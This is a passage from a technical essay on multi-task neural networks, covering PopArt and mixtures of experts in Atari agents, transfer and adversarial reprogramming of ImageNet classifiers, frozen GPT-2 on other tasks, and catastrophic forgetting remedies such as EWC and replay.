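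| IMPALA, shared | 1 | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt, shared | 1 | 110.7% | 107.0% |

With PopArt, the median on real points rose from 0.3 to 107.0 percent. The extra value outputs add some weights, so Hessel and colleagues also trained a network with these outputs but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, which means the extra weights do not explain the gain. The value outputs are used only to compute updates during training. At test time the agent uses only the policy, which receives no game label.

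This is strong evidence that the near-total failure on real points came from the training procedure. The layers that choose the actions had the same design in both networks, and changing how the updates were scaled was enough to raise the median above the human level. But the 57 specialists with clipped rewards still had a much higher median, so PopArt removed one obstacle to sharing weights while something else still limited the shared network.

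In DeepMind Lab, Hessel and colleagues also found that the agent was limited by its set of actions. None of the original nine actions let it look up or down, so it could not solve some of the tasks. They gave it 15 actions, including looking up and down, and plain IMPALA then scored 58.4 percent, compared with a best of 49.4 percent in the earlier paper. Adding PopArt raised the score to 72.8 percent.

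### When two games pull the weights in opposite directions

PopArt evens out the size of the updates from different games but does nothing about their direction. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two games, meaning the lists of slopes of their losses with respect to the shared weights. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖‖g₂‖)

where g₁·g₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the cosine is negative, a small step that lowers one game's loss raises the other's. Machine-learning researchers call this *gradient conflict*.

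Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss gradients for games 1 and 2 are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, and their cosine is −0.6. A small step for game 1 alone, with learning rate η, would raise game 2's loss by 0.6η. A joint step uses the sum of the gradients, (0.4, 0.8), and lowers each loss by 0.4η. Both losses still fall, but less than half as fast as they would if each game were trained alone.

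If game 1 has larger rewards and its gradient is (10, 0), the sum is (9.4, 0.8), and the joint step raises game 2's loss by 5η. Rescaling the gradients would fix this case, but not every case. Two gradients of equal size that point in exactly opposite directions cancel out, and neither game improves. Several similar games can also outweigh a different one. If two games both have the gradient (1, 0) and a third has (−0.6, 0.8), the sum is (1.4, 0.8), and the third game's loss rises by 0.2η even though all three gradients are the same size.

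Gradient conflict means that the two games' gradients push the current weights in conflicting directions. A different setting of the weights may still work well for both games.

### Learning Pong and losing Seaquest

In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied interference in UniZero, a successor to MuZero. Like MuZero, UniZero searches ahead with a learned model of the game, called a *world model*. The researchers trained one UniZero transformer on eight Atari games. It learned Pong and stayed good at it, but its Seaquest score improved for a while and then collapsed.

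Around the time of the collapse, there was a sharp rise in the share of *dormant neurons*, units whose output stays at or near zero. A dormant unit contributes almost nothing to later layers, and gradient descent barely changes the weights leading out of it, for the same reason that the last digit's weights never moved in Marcus's even-number experiment. A network with many dormant units has trouble learning anything new, which is called *loss of plasticity*. The numbers in UniZero's internal description of the game also grew out of control.

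Pu and colleagues blame the collapse on two causes: easy games whose gradients overwhelmed those of harder ones, and a shared network that failed to keep features distinct for different games. The timing fits but does not prove this, since dormant units could be a symptom of the collapse. Better evidence comes from the changes they tried one at a time:

- Giving the network a label for the current game sped up early learning in simple games but brought little lasting benefit in complex ones.
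- Replacing the layers that process the image made no significant difference.
- Forcing the internal numbers to stay within a fixed range prevented the collapse but held down the final scores.
- Reweighting the games' gradients to reduce conflict helped in some games only, and made each training step about 40 percent slower.
- Replacing part of the transformer with a *mixture of experts* gave the largest and most consistent gain.

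The label's failure makes a missing input an unlikely cause of the collapse. The fixed range prevented the collapse even though all the weights were still shared, so sharing them did not make it inevitable.

### Mixtures of experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same blocks of weights. A mixture of experts replaces some of these blocks with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small *router* that selects which experts process each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Pu and colleagues' new model, ScaleZero, has eight experts, from which the router picks one per token, plus another that processes every token. On Atari, the researchers gave ScaleZero half as many transformer blocks as UniZero to keep the total number of weights comparable.

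If the router sends Pong's tokens to one expert and Seaquest's to another, updates for Pong don't change Seaquest's expert, so the two games cannot conflict there. They can still conflict in the parts of the network that all games share.

Pu and colleagues derive an approximate upper bound on the conflict in such a layer. Early in training, when K tasks choose among M experts at random, the bound is proportional to

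1 − M!/((M − K)!·Mᴷ)

which is the probability that at least two tasks choose the same expert. For two tasks and eight experts it is 1/8, but for eight tasks it is 99.8 percent. Having several experts is therefore not enough in itself. The router has to learn to keep conflicting games apart, and with 26 games and eight experts some games must share.

The researchers tested ScaleZero on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only a small fraction of the training play IMPALA had. The table also includes Mixture-of-World Models (MoW) and STORM, the single-game method that MoW builds on.

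| Agent on 26 Atari games | Networks | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero specialists | 26 | 38% | 21% |
| UniZero, shared | 1 | 31% | 16% |
| ScaleZero, shared | 1 | 39% | 16% |
| STORM specialists, rerun | 26 | 114.2% | 42.5% |
| MoW, shared | 1 | 110.4% | 37.7% |

Pu and colleagues describe ScaleZero as on par with single-task agents. This is true of its mean score, but its median is below that of the single-task agents and no higher than that of the plain shared UniZero, so the experts raised some scores without raising the median. ScaleZero also has separate output layers for each game. Unlike the PopArt policy, it has to be told which game it is playing and would need a new output layer for a new game.

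ScaleZero also came close to the specialists on tasks other than Atari games. The researchers trained one version on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. It averaged 769.7 points, against 787.2 for 18 separate networks, and had a slightly higher median. The scores differed more on some individual tasks. ScaleZero scored 574.2 against the specialist's 810.7 at spinning an object with a robotic finger, but 501.0 against 400.3 at swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. Another version, trained on four text adventures, matched the specialists in three and scored 280 against 295 in the fourth.

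The researchers also tried adding capacity during training. The program stops practising a task once it reaches a target score. It then freezes the existing weights and adds small sets of new ones for the unsolved tasks, much as Schmidhuber had proposed for ONE. On the control tasks, this variant matched the specialists with 28.5 percent less interaction than standard ScaleZero needed.

### One agent with twelve experts

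In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the network further. They began with STORM, which learns a world model of a single game and trains its policy inside the model's predictions. When they added a game label and trained one STORM network on all 26 games, it failed. It still failed when they gave it several image encoders, which turn a picture into a compact code. This suggested that the problem was in the transformer that predicts what happens next.

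MoW has twelve expert transformers. Its router selects three of them based on the game's label, so each expert processes whole stretches of a game instead of scattered tokens. The experts' outputs then pass through one transformer that all the games share. MoW also has twelve sets of image encoders and decoders, and a single policy network that chooses the actions in every game. To decide which games should share an encoder, the researchers run a short warm-up phase and then group games with similar gradients. Random groups gave worse results.

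The single MoW agent had a mean score of 110.4 percent. The 26 STORM networks had a mean of 114.2 percent when Zhang and colleagues reran them, compared with the 126.7 percent originally published for STORM. MoW's files take up 972.5 megabytes, about half of the 1,977.5 megabytes for the 26 STORM networks.

MoW beat the rerun specialists in 13 games and lost to them in 12. In the remaining game, Freeway, both scored zero. Sharing cannot explain the zero, since a network trained only on Freeway did no better. Nor can it explain the low score in Private Eye, where MoW scored 92 points and the specialist 100, while a human scores 69,571.

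MoW's 110.4 percent and PopArt's 110.7 percent aren't directly comparable, because MoW's figure is a mean and PopArt's is a median, and they cover different sets of games and very different amounts of play. A few games can raise a mean a lot. In Boxing, a human scores 12 points and MoW scores 79, a normalised score of about 658 percent. Boxing and Krull together contribute about 48 of MoW's 110 percentage points.

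A new form of the imbalance that PopArt corrected also appeared in MoW. Games with large losses dominated the training and made it unstable, so MoW scales those losses down. MoW therefore depended on a change to the training procedure as well as on its new architecture.

The experts weaken the claim that one network learned all the games. If every game had its own encoder, transformer and policy, the model would be 26 specialists stored in one file. MoW shares much more than that, with twelve experts for 26 games and one policy for all of them. But Zhang and colleagues found that removing the shared transformer reduced performance only modestly, while removing the experts reduced it much more. They attribute this to the Atari games having relatively little structure in common. MoW halves the storage needed, but a network that shared everything would need far less.

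A fully shared network may still be able to match the specialists, because the plain versions of UniZero and STORM failed with particular sizes, losses and amounts of play. Hessel and colleagues improved on IMPALA's 0.3 percent by rescaling the updates. Without their result, that score could have been mistaken for proof that one small network had no room for 57 games.

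## Image classifiers put to tasks they were not trained for

The shared Atari networks were tested only on games they had been trained on. Another way to look for a limit is to reuse the weights of a network trained on one task for other tasks. When Soemers and colleagues tried this with board games, the copied weights mostly failed without retraining. Researchers have had more success with image classifiers, especially those trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

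### Replacing the last layer

The last hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier turns a photograph into a list of numbers, f, called *features*. The output layer then computes a score for each class k,

s_k = u_k·f + b_k

where u_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant. The highest score decides the answer. To reuse the network, researchers remove this output layer, attach a new one with a score for each new class, and train only the new layer on labelled examples. All the other weights stay frozen. If two kinds of flower produce the same f, no choice of u and b can tell them apart, so the new layer's accuracy depends on how much the old training happened to leave in f.

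In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested this at every depth. They split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on A. They then copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on B. In a control, they copied the layers from a network trained on B, so a change of task could not explain any loss of accuracy there.

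The first two layers, which detect features such as edges and patches of colour, transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell when more layers were copied, but in the middle of the network it fell in the control too. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and gradient descent could not find matching upper layers again once the lower ones were frozen. Part of what looks like specialisation is therefore a difficulty in training. Specialisation in A's classes caused most of the loss only in layers 6 and 7.

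Random halves of ImageNet are similar, since each contains several kinds of cat. Yosinski and colleagues also split the classes into man-made and natural things. Copying seven layers from a network trained on one of these halves reduced accuracy on the other by 25 percent, compared with 8 percent for random halves. Copied layers still did better than frozen random ones, which gave near-chance accuracy when there were three or more. When the copied layers were trained further, the networks were on average 1.6 percent more accurate than networks trained only on the half being tested.

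### Where ImageNet features run out

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 image datasets other than ImageNet. Networks that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on the other datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 when only a new output layer was trained and 0.96 with *fine-tuning*, which trains all the weights further. But the 0.99 correlation held only when all the networks had the same ImageNet training settings. Some common settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but made the features much worse for other tasks. A network's score on its own task therefore does not fully predict how well its weights can be reused.

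Fine-tuning beat training from random weights in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, though sometimes by very little. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes defined by make, model and year, the best network reached 93.3 percent accuracy with fine-tuning and 92.7 percent from random weights. On a dataset of aircraft types, the figures were 89.0 and 88.8 percent. ImageNet contains more car photographs than Stanford Cars but sorts them into only ten broad classes, such as "sports car", so distinguishing two models of sports car would have done little to improve the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

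A theoretical analysis by Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, describes a similar effect. They study a network with one hidden layer after a single step of gradient descent. With two training classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the step adds a component to the features that depends on an input x only through β·x, where

β = (1/n)·Σ yᵢxᵢ

and n is the number of training examples. If the classes are the same size, β is half the difference between their average inputs. Suppose these averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that β = (1, 0). Two new classes centred on (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.8, 0.5) give β·x values of 0.8 and −0.8, and the learned component separates them. Classes centred on (0.8, 0.5) and (0.8, −0.5) both give 0.8. They differ only in a direction that the training labels never made relevant, so what the network learned is no help in telling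 them apart.

Practical networks have more layers and train for far longer, but Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on real photographs. Features usually grouped new classes better when those classes came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding related training classes improved the grouping, but adding dissimilar ones did not.

Other recent work finds limits of the same sort:

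- *A Comparative Study of Custom CNNs, Pre-trained Models, and Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently beat frozen ImageNet features, and suggests that reuse alone may not be enough when textures, colours or imaging conditions differ.
- In skin diagnosis, according to *Mitigating Overfitting in Medical Imaging* (2025), ImageNet models overfit (fit the training examples at the expense of new ones) sooner than models first trained on closer data.
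- *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) finds that earlier training matters most when the new task has few examples and adds little when it has many. Kornblith and colleagues had seen this with aircraft, where training from scratch caught up at only 1,600 images.
- *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) covers a different technique, which trains a new network to copy how an old one combines parts of an image. For some families of networks this did worse than no transfer at all, even after five times as much training.

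### Changing the task without changing a weight

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) used an ImageNet classifier for new tasks without changing its weights or output layer. They placed a small image from the new task in the middle of a large coloured pattern, gave the result to the classifier and read the ImageNet label it returned as an answer to the new task. In their first task, counting squares, the classifier's third label, "white shark", stood for three squares and its tenth, "ostrich", for ten.

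The pattern P is the same for every image:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X = X̃ + P

Here X̃ is the small image padded with zeros to full size. W holds the adjustable numbers, and the mask M is 0 where the small image sits and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1, the range of the pixel values. If h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for the correct answer y, the problem is to find the W that minimises

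−log p(h(y) | X) + λ‖W‖²

where p is the classifier's probability for that label and λ sets the penalty on large values. Gradient descent solves this in the usual way, except that it adjusts the pattern and leaves the network's weights alone. For counting squares, the image measured 299 × 299 pixels with a 36 × 36 centre, which left about 264,000 adjustable numbers in the border.

Elsayed and colleagues also tried MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy on test images, where guessing would score about 10 percent.

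| ImageNet network | Counting squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, pixels shuffled | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 97.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 97.2% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 96.9% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 96.8% | 17.6% |
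| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 97.2% | 93.3% |

The border does the job of the input t in the AND/OR unit: it selects which function the fixed weights compute. In a purely linear network it could only add a constant to each output, whatever the small image showed. Hidden units that switch on and off allow much more. Take a network with two such units and the output

max(0, x + p) − max(0, 2x − p)

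where x is the brightness of a pixel, between 0 and 1, and p is the border's contribution. With p = 0 the output is x − 2x = −x, so a brighter pixel lowers it. With p = 2 the second unit is off for every x, the output is x + 2, and a brighter pixel raises it. The border has reversed the effect of the pixel without changing a weight.

These experiments refute the strictest reading of the claim that a network does one task. The network classifies photographs without the border and counts squares when the border is added, with the same weights and the same input and output format.

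### Reprogramming networks with random weights

Five of the six untrained networks in the last column of the table did badly, so ImageNet training seems to have made the trained ones reprogrammable. Elsayed and colleagues drew that conclusion, but they also suggested that the untrained networks might have done badly because their random weights were poorly scaled.

*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) gives good evidence for the second explanation. The networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which shift and rescale their inputs using averages recorded during training. In an untrained network, the default averages make these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić set the averages by passing 50 images of random noise through each network, then froze the network and searched for a pattern. They also blended each digit faintly into the whole pattern, which worked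 better than a border. Five of their six untrained networks reached between 88.8 and 91.8 percent on MNIST, and the sixth reached 72.0 percent.

MNIST is also an easy test. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) reports that a linear classifier reaches 92 percent accuracy on the raw pixels. Shuffling every image in the same way does not affect that accuracy, because the classifier has a separate weight for each pixel. The high scores on shuffled digits are therefore weak evidence that ImageNet weights hold general-purpose knowledge. The trained networks did score a few points higher than the untrained ones, but the two papers used different methods.

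Englert and Lazić also proved that a network with random weights can be put to a new task. Their theorem covers a simple two-class task and networks with one hidden layer and no more hidden units than inputs. With that few units, some input pattern can shift each unit by any chosen amount. The proof uses a pattern that doesn't shift the units that help with the new task and pushes the unhelpful ones towards "off", as in the example with p = 2. For large enough inputs, the expected accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

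A second theorem shows that training can remove this flexibility. If such a network trains indefinitely on certain cleanly separated classes, every hidden unit ends up either inactive or pointing in one of two directions. For any assignment of old labels to new ones fixed in advance, no pattern then works for half of the possible directions for the new task, and accuracy falls towards chance. In that setting, training makes the network narrower than one with the same architecture and random weights. Englert and Lazić left open whether long training does this to large practical networks.

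### From a trick to a method

Reprogramming began as a security concern, because an attacker might use it to steal computing time from an online service. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) surveys its later use as an efficient way to work with scarce data. One group adapted a speech-command model to classify time series such as heart recordings, and it matched or beat the best earlier method on 19 of 30 datasets. Others adapted ImageNet classifiers to detect autism from maps of correlated brain activity, or to classify DNA sequences. Researchers also turned commercial image services into medical classifiers for about 20 dollars, without access to the models' weights.

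Chen gives two conditions for the method. The new inputs must be no larger than the old ones, and there must be no more new classes than old. He also reports a theorem that limits the error on the new task:

new error ≤ old error + 2√K·D

K is the number of old classes, and D measures how far the network's outputs for the new data are from its outputs for the old data. The limit suggests choosing an accurate network and a pattern that makes the two sets of outputs alike. But it is a weak guarantee. With 1,000 classes, 2√K is about 63, and the error as the theorem defines it can never exceed about 1.41, so the limit is higher than the largest possible error unless D is below about 0.02.

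*Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021), a study of 14 tasks, offers another explanation. One pattern has to work for every image, so it should work best when the images' gradients for changing it point in similar directions. Similarly, games can share weights more easily when their gradients are aligned. Englert and Lazić object that in this study's experiments, alignment measured before reprogramming did not significantly predict success. Only alignment measured afterwards correlated significantly with success.

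In many cases the pattern may matter less than how people read the outputs. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 12 datasets using one frozen ImageNet network, ResNet-18. A trained pattern with randomly assigned labels, as in the original method, averaged 27.2 percent accuracy. Replacing the random assignment with a learned linear layer on top of the 1,000 outputs raised the average to 56.3 percent. An untrained pattern averaged 68.6 percent with a linear readout computed from the average outputs for each new class and how those outputs vary together. Training the pattern as well added only 0.7 points.

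On a dataset of flowers, accuracy rose from 11.0 percent with random labels to 88.0 percent with the new readout. The 1,000 scores already held most of the information needed to tell flowers apart, but the random labels discarded it. Accuracy on Stanford Cars reached only 34.9 percent, perhaps because ImageNet's broad car classes leave out the finer differences. On photographs of house numbers, the new readout alone scored 72.3 percent, slightly below the original method's 73.5 percent, and also training the input pattern raised accuracy to 77.0 percent. Changing the input seems to help most where the outputs contain too little information about the new task. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) groups these methods with the prompts people write for language models, since both change the input to a fixed network.

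### A text model applied to images and proteins

Lu and colleagues went further from the original task. They froze two parts of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had trained on text: the *self-attention* layers, which pass information between tokens, and the *feedforward* layers, which process each token separately. They trained new input and output layers, the numbers that encode each token's position, and the *layer norm* parameters, which rescale and shift signals. In the 12-layer model, these came to about 107,000 parameters, or 0.086 percent of the total.

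The seven tasks ranged from recalling strings of bits to predicting how a protein folds. For images, each token was a small patch or, in a harder version of CIFAR-10, a single grey pixel. ListOps asks for the result of nested operations such as the maximum of a list. Lu and colleagues compared the text-trained weights with frozen weights from other sources:

| Task | Text | Images | Recalling bits | Random |
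|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75.8% |
| XOR of two bit strings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% | 34.3% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 72.5% | 62.6% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10, single pixels | 38.6% | 43.0% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Training on text helped on most tasks, but random weights often did nearly as well. The scale of the weights explained some of the remaining gap, but not all of it. When Lu and colleagues drew random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's, accuracy rose from 91.7 to 97.2 percent on MNIST and to 100 percent on bit recall, but fell to 56.5 percent on CIFAR-10.

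Lu and colleagues also reported that the frozen model performed about as well as transformers fully trained on each task. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) traced this result to the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate for nearly every task, just below the point where training the whole network breaks down. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates and chose the best for each network. They also fixed a fault in ListOps that had cut long problems short.

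| Network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Text-trained, frozen | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Random weights, all trained | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Text-trained, all trained | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

With proper tuning, training the whole network beat freezing it on all four tasks. Frozen text-trained weights still beat frozen random ones by 0.5 to 10.5 points, so training on text helped with images and arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 4.5 points over the random network's 61.8 percent, which came from the architecture and the small trained parts.

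### What people had to add

None of these networks performed a new task until someone had collected labelled examples, run gradient descent or computed a readout, and decided what the outputs would mean. An ImageNet classifier given a picture of four squares without the border still returns one of its 1,000 classes. The multi-game model MAV, by contrast, needs only a different header to switch from chess to Hex. The original classifiers were therefore narrow in use, though their weights could serve other tasks.

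Some of that narrowness is easy to remove. Engineers can freeze the old weights, keep the ImageNet output layer and add another for flowers. The combined network does both tasks with the same hidden layers, so the limit to 1,000 classes came from the output layer. Adding an output layer works only as far as the frozen features capture what the new task needs, and they mostly don't for telling car models apart. Fine-tuning can add the missing distinctions, but it changes the weights the first task depends on.

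## Learning tasks one after another, and why networks forget

Training a network on a new task usually makes it worse at the old one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This is the strongest evidence that something in standard deep learning tends to keep networks narrow, because it happens even when one network could easily do both tasks.

### Why training on B erases A

Take a unit with two weights that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 1). The squared errors are

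L_A = (w₁ − 1)²

L_B = (w₁ + w₂ − 3)²

Suppose training on A has left the weights at (1, 0), which solves A exactly, and the unit now trains on B alone. L_B has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at (2, 1). The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has gone from 1 to 2, because L_B has no term for A's target and the growing error on A did not affect the updates.

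The weights (1, 2) solve both tasks. Gradient descent on L_A + L_B finds them from any starting point, if the learning rate is small enough. The unit stopped solving task A only because the data for the two tasks came one after the other.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem as "catastrophic interference" in 1989. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (Guha and Lakshman, 2024) cites their 1989 paper as one of the original works on the subject.

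Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, measured the effect in larger networks. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a convolutional network on one task after another, then trained the same design on all 20 tasks together. They repeated the experiment with wider layers.

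| Width | Just after learning each task | After the whole sequence | Trained on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 81.1% | 47.1% | 81.4% |
| 2× | 82.9% | 49.7% | 83.6% |
| 4× | 83.9% | 53.8% | 84.4% |
| 8× | 87.5% | 59.7% | 84.8% |

Even the narrowest network averaged 81.4 percent when it learned all 20 tasks together. When it learned them in sequence, it learned each task about equally well but then forgot much of what it had learned. Too little capacity cannot explain this forgetting, since the joint training showed that the network could hold all 20 tasks.

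Making the network eight times as wide cut the forgetting of the first task from 42 to 31 percentage points, but adding layers did not help and sometimes made forgetting worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that in wide networks the gradients of different tasks are closer to perpendicular, so a step that improves one task disturbs the others less. But the widest network trained on the tasks in sequence was more than 20 points less accurate than the narrowest one trained on all the tasks together.

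Guha and Lakshman derived an upper limit on how far a network's outputs for an old task drift during later training. The limit shrinks as the network's width W grows, in proportion to W^−β. They measured how far the weights move and found β ≈ 0.31 for rotated handwritten digits and 0.12 for pictures of clothing. Doubling the width therefore lowers the limit by 19 percent for the digits and 8 percent for the clothing, and halving the limit takes a network about 9 times as wide for the digits and 320 times as wide for the clothing. The proof assumes that weights move less in wider networks, which researchers have often observed but rarely proved. In tests with up to 65,536 units per layer, extra width helped less as the networks got wider.

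### Protecting the important weights

If B's loss contains nothing about A, one remedy is to add something. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trains on B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of training on A, Fᵢ estimates how much A depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The penalty acts like springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to A. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum equals the second derivative of A's loss, or how sharply the loss curves upward as the weight moves.

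In the two-weight example, the second derivative of L_A is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so the penalty is λ(w₁ − 1)². This leaves w₂ free to change, and training on B ends at (1, 2) with both tasks solved. A penalty that treats all weights alike does worse. With both values of F set to 1 and λ = 4, training stops at (1.5, 0.5), where the unit outputs 1.5 for A and 2 for B, both wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to work in large networks because many settings of the weights perform equally well, so a solution for task B probably lies close to the one for task A. They tested it on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Pulling every weight equally strongly toward its old value preserved more of the first task but prevented the network from learning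 the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

They then trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each game several times. They capped each human-normalised score at 1, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the agent never played more than one game well at a time. With EWC it learned several games, though it did not match ten separate DQNs. A few game-specific weights and a separate store of recent play for each game also helped the agent.

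A further test suggests why EWC fell short. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only to weights that the Fisher estimate rated as irrelevant to a game, and the score still dropped, so the estimate had understated the importance of some weights. EWC also penalises changes to each weight separately. If task A depended only on the sum w₁ + w₂, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount would not affect performance on task A, but EWC would penalise both changes.

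Protecting old weights can also slow new learning. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper that reuses the title *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes new tasks slightly harder to learn.

### Replaying old data

A more direct remedy is *replay*, which mixes examples of old tasks into the training data for the new one. Schmidhuber's ONE depends on it, and DQN's store of past frames serves the same purpose within a single game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of old examples has to grow with each one, though recent work on language models suggests that the store can be small.

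Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on general web text. They then fine-tuned them on narrower material such as research papers, e-mails and computer code. Larger models forgot less of the general text. Making just 1 percent of the fine-tuning data old text prevented most of the forgetting, with little effect on what the models learned. The rise in the loss on the general text closely followed the formula

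rise = A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of fine-tuning tokens and p the share of old data. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. For research papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. Setting p to 0.01 multiplies N by 1 + 5.44 = 6.44, so 1 percent of old data protects the model about as well as making it 6.4 times larger. The first term of the formula falls to a quarter of its former value.

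Language models can even do without stored data, because they can generate text that resembles what they trained on. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) first tested this with a tiny transformer that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks as it learned each new one. When a frozen copy of the model generated practice examples of the earlier tasks, the forgetting disappeared.

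They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They penalized changes to the model's predictions on text it had generated itself, which kept its scores on general-knowledge tests almost intact. Developers already use such methods. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing original and self-generated data into the further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model.

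Replay cannot add capacity, however. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned it on more Spanish. When the initial training used 20 tokens per weight, the model could improve its Spanish without losing English. When it used 17,000 tokens per weight, the model had little spare capacity left, and every improvement in Spanish made its English worse, no matter how strong the penalty. The limit in this case comes from the network itself, though a larger network would have a higher one.

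Replay worked much less well for the world model in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The model had five million weights and had learned 70 simulated control tasks, such as walking and handling objects. The researchers trained it on ten new tasks at once and measured how much of its average score on the original 70 it kept.

| Method | Old score kept | Learning of the new tasks |
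|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.6% | – |
| Replay | 42.0% | good |
| EWC | 86.0% | limited |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 93.5% | best |

Their method stores a few of the best old trajectories and trains the adapted model to match the original model's outputs on them. When they removed this step, the average score on the old tasks fell from 43.5 to 17.1 out of 100.

The difference from language models probably comes from the targets. In stored text, the correct next word never changes. In reinforcement learning, part of the target is the network's own estimate of future reward, as in DQN's loss. If that estimate drifts during training on new tasks, the targets for the old data drift too. Shen and colleagues give a similar explanation. Shen's method and the penalty that Marek and colleagues used both keep the outputs on old inputs fixed but let the weights move. This avoids EWC's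 problem with weight changes that cancel out.

### When a network stops learning

Training on many tasks in turn can also make a network less able to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a long sequence of tasks made from ImageNet. Each task was to distinguish two of 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses, which allows about half a million pairs. They trained the network on 1,200 images for each pair and tested it on 200 others, then gave it a new output layer for the next pair but kept the same hidden layers.

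The tasks do not get harder, so a falling score means the network is learning less well. Forgetting does not affect the score, because the test always covers the newest task. The networks got up to 88 percent of the answers right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a drop from 89 to 77 percent.

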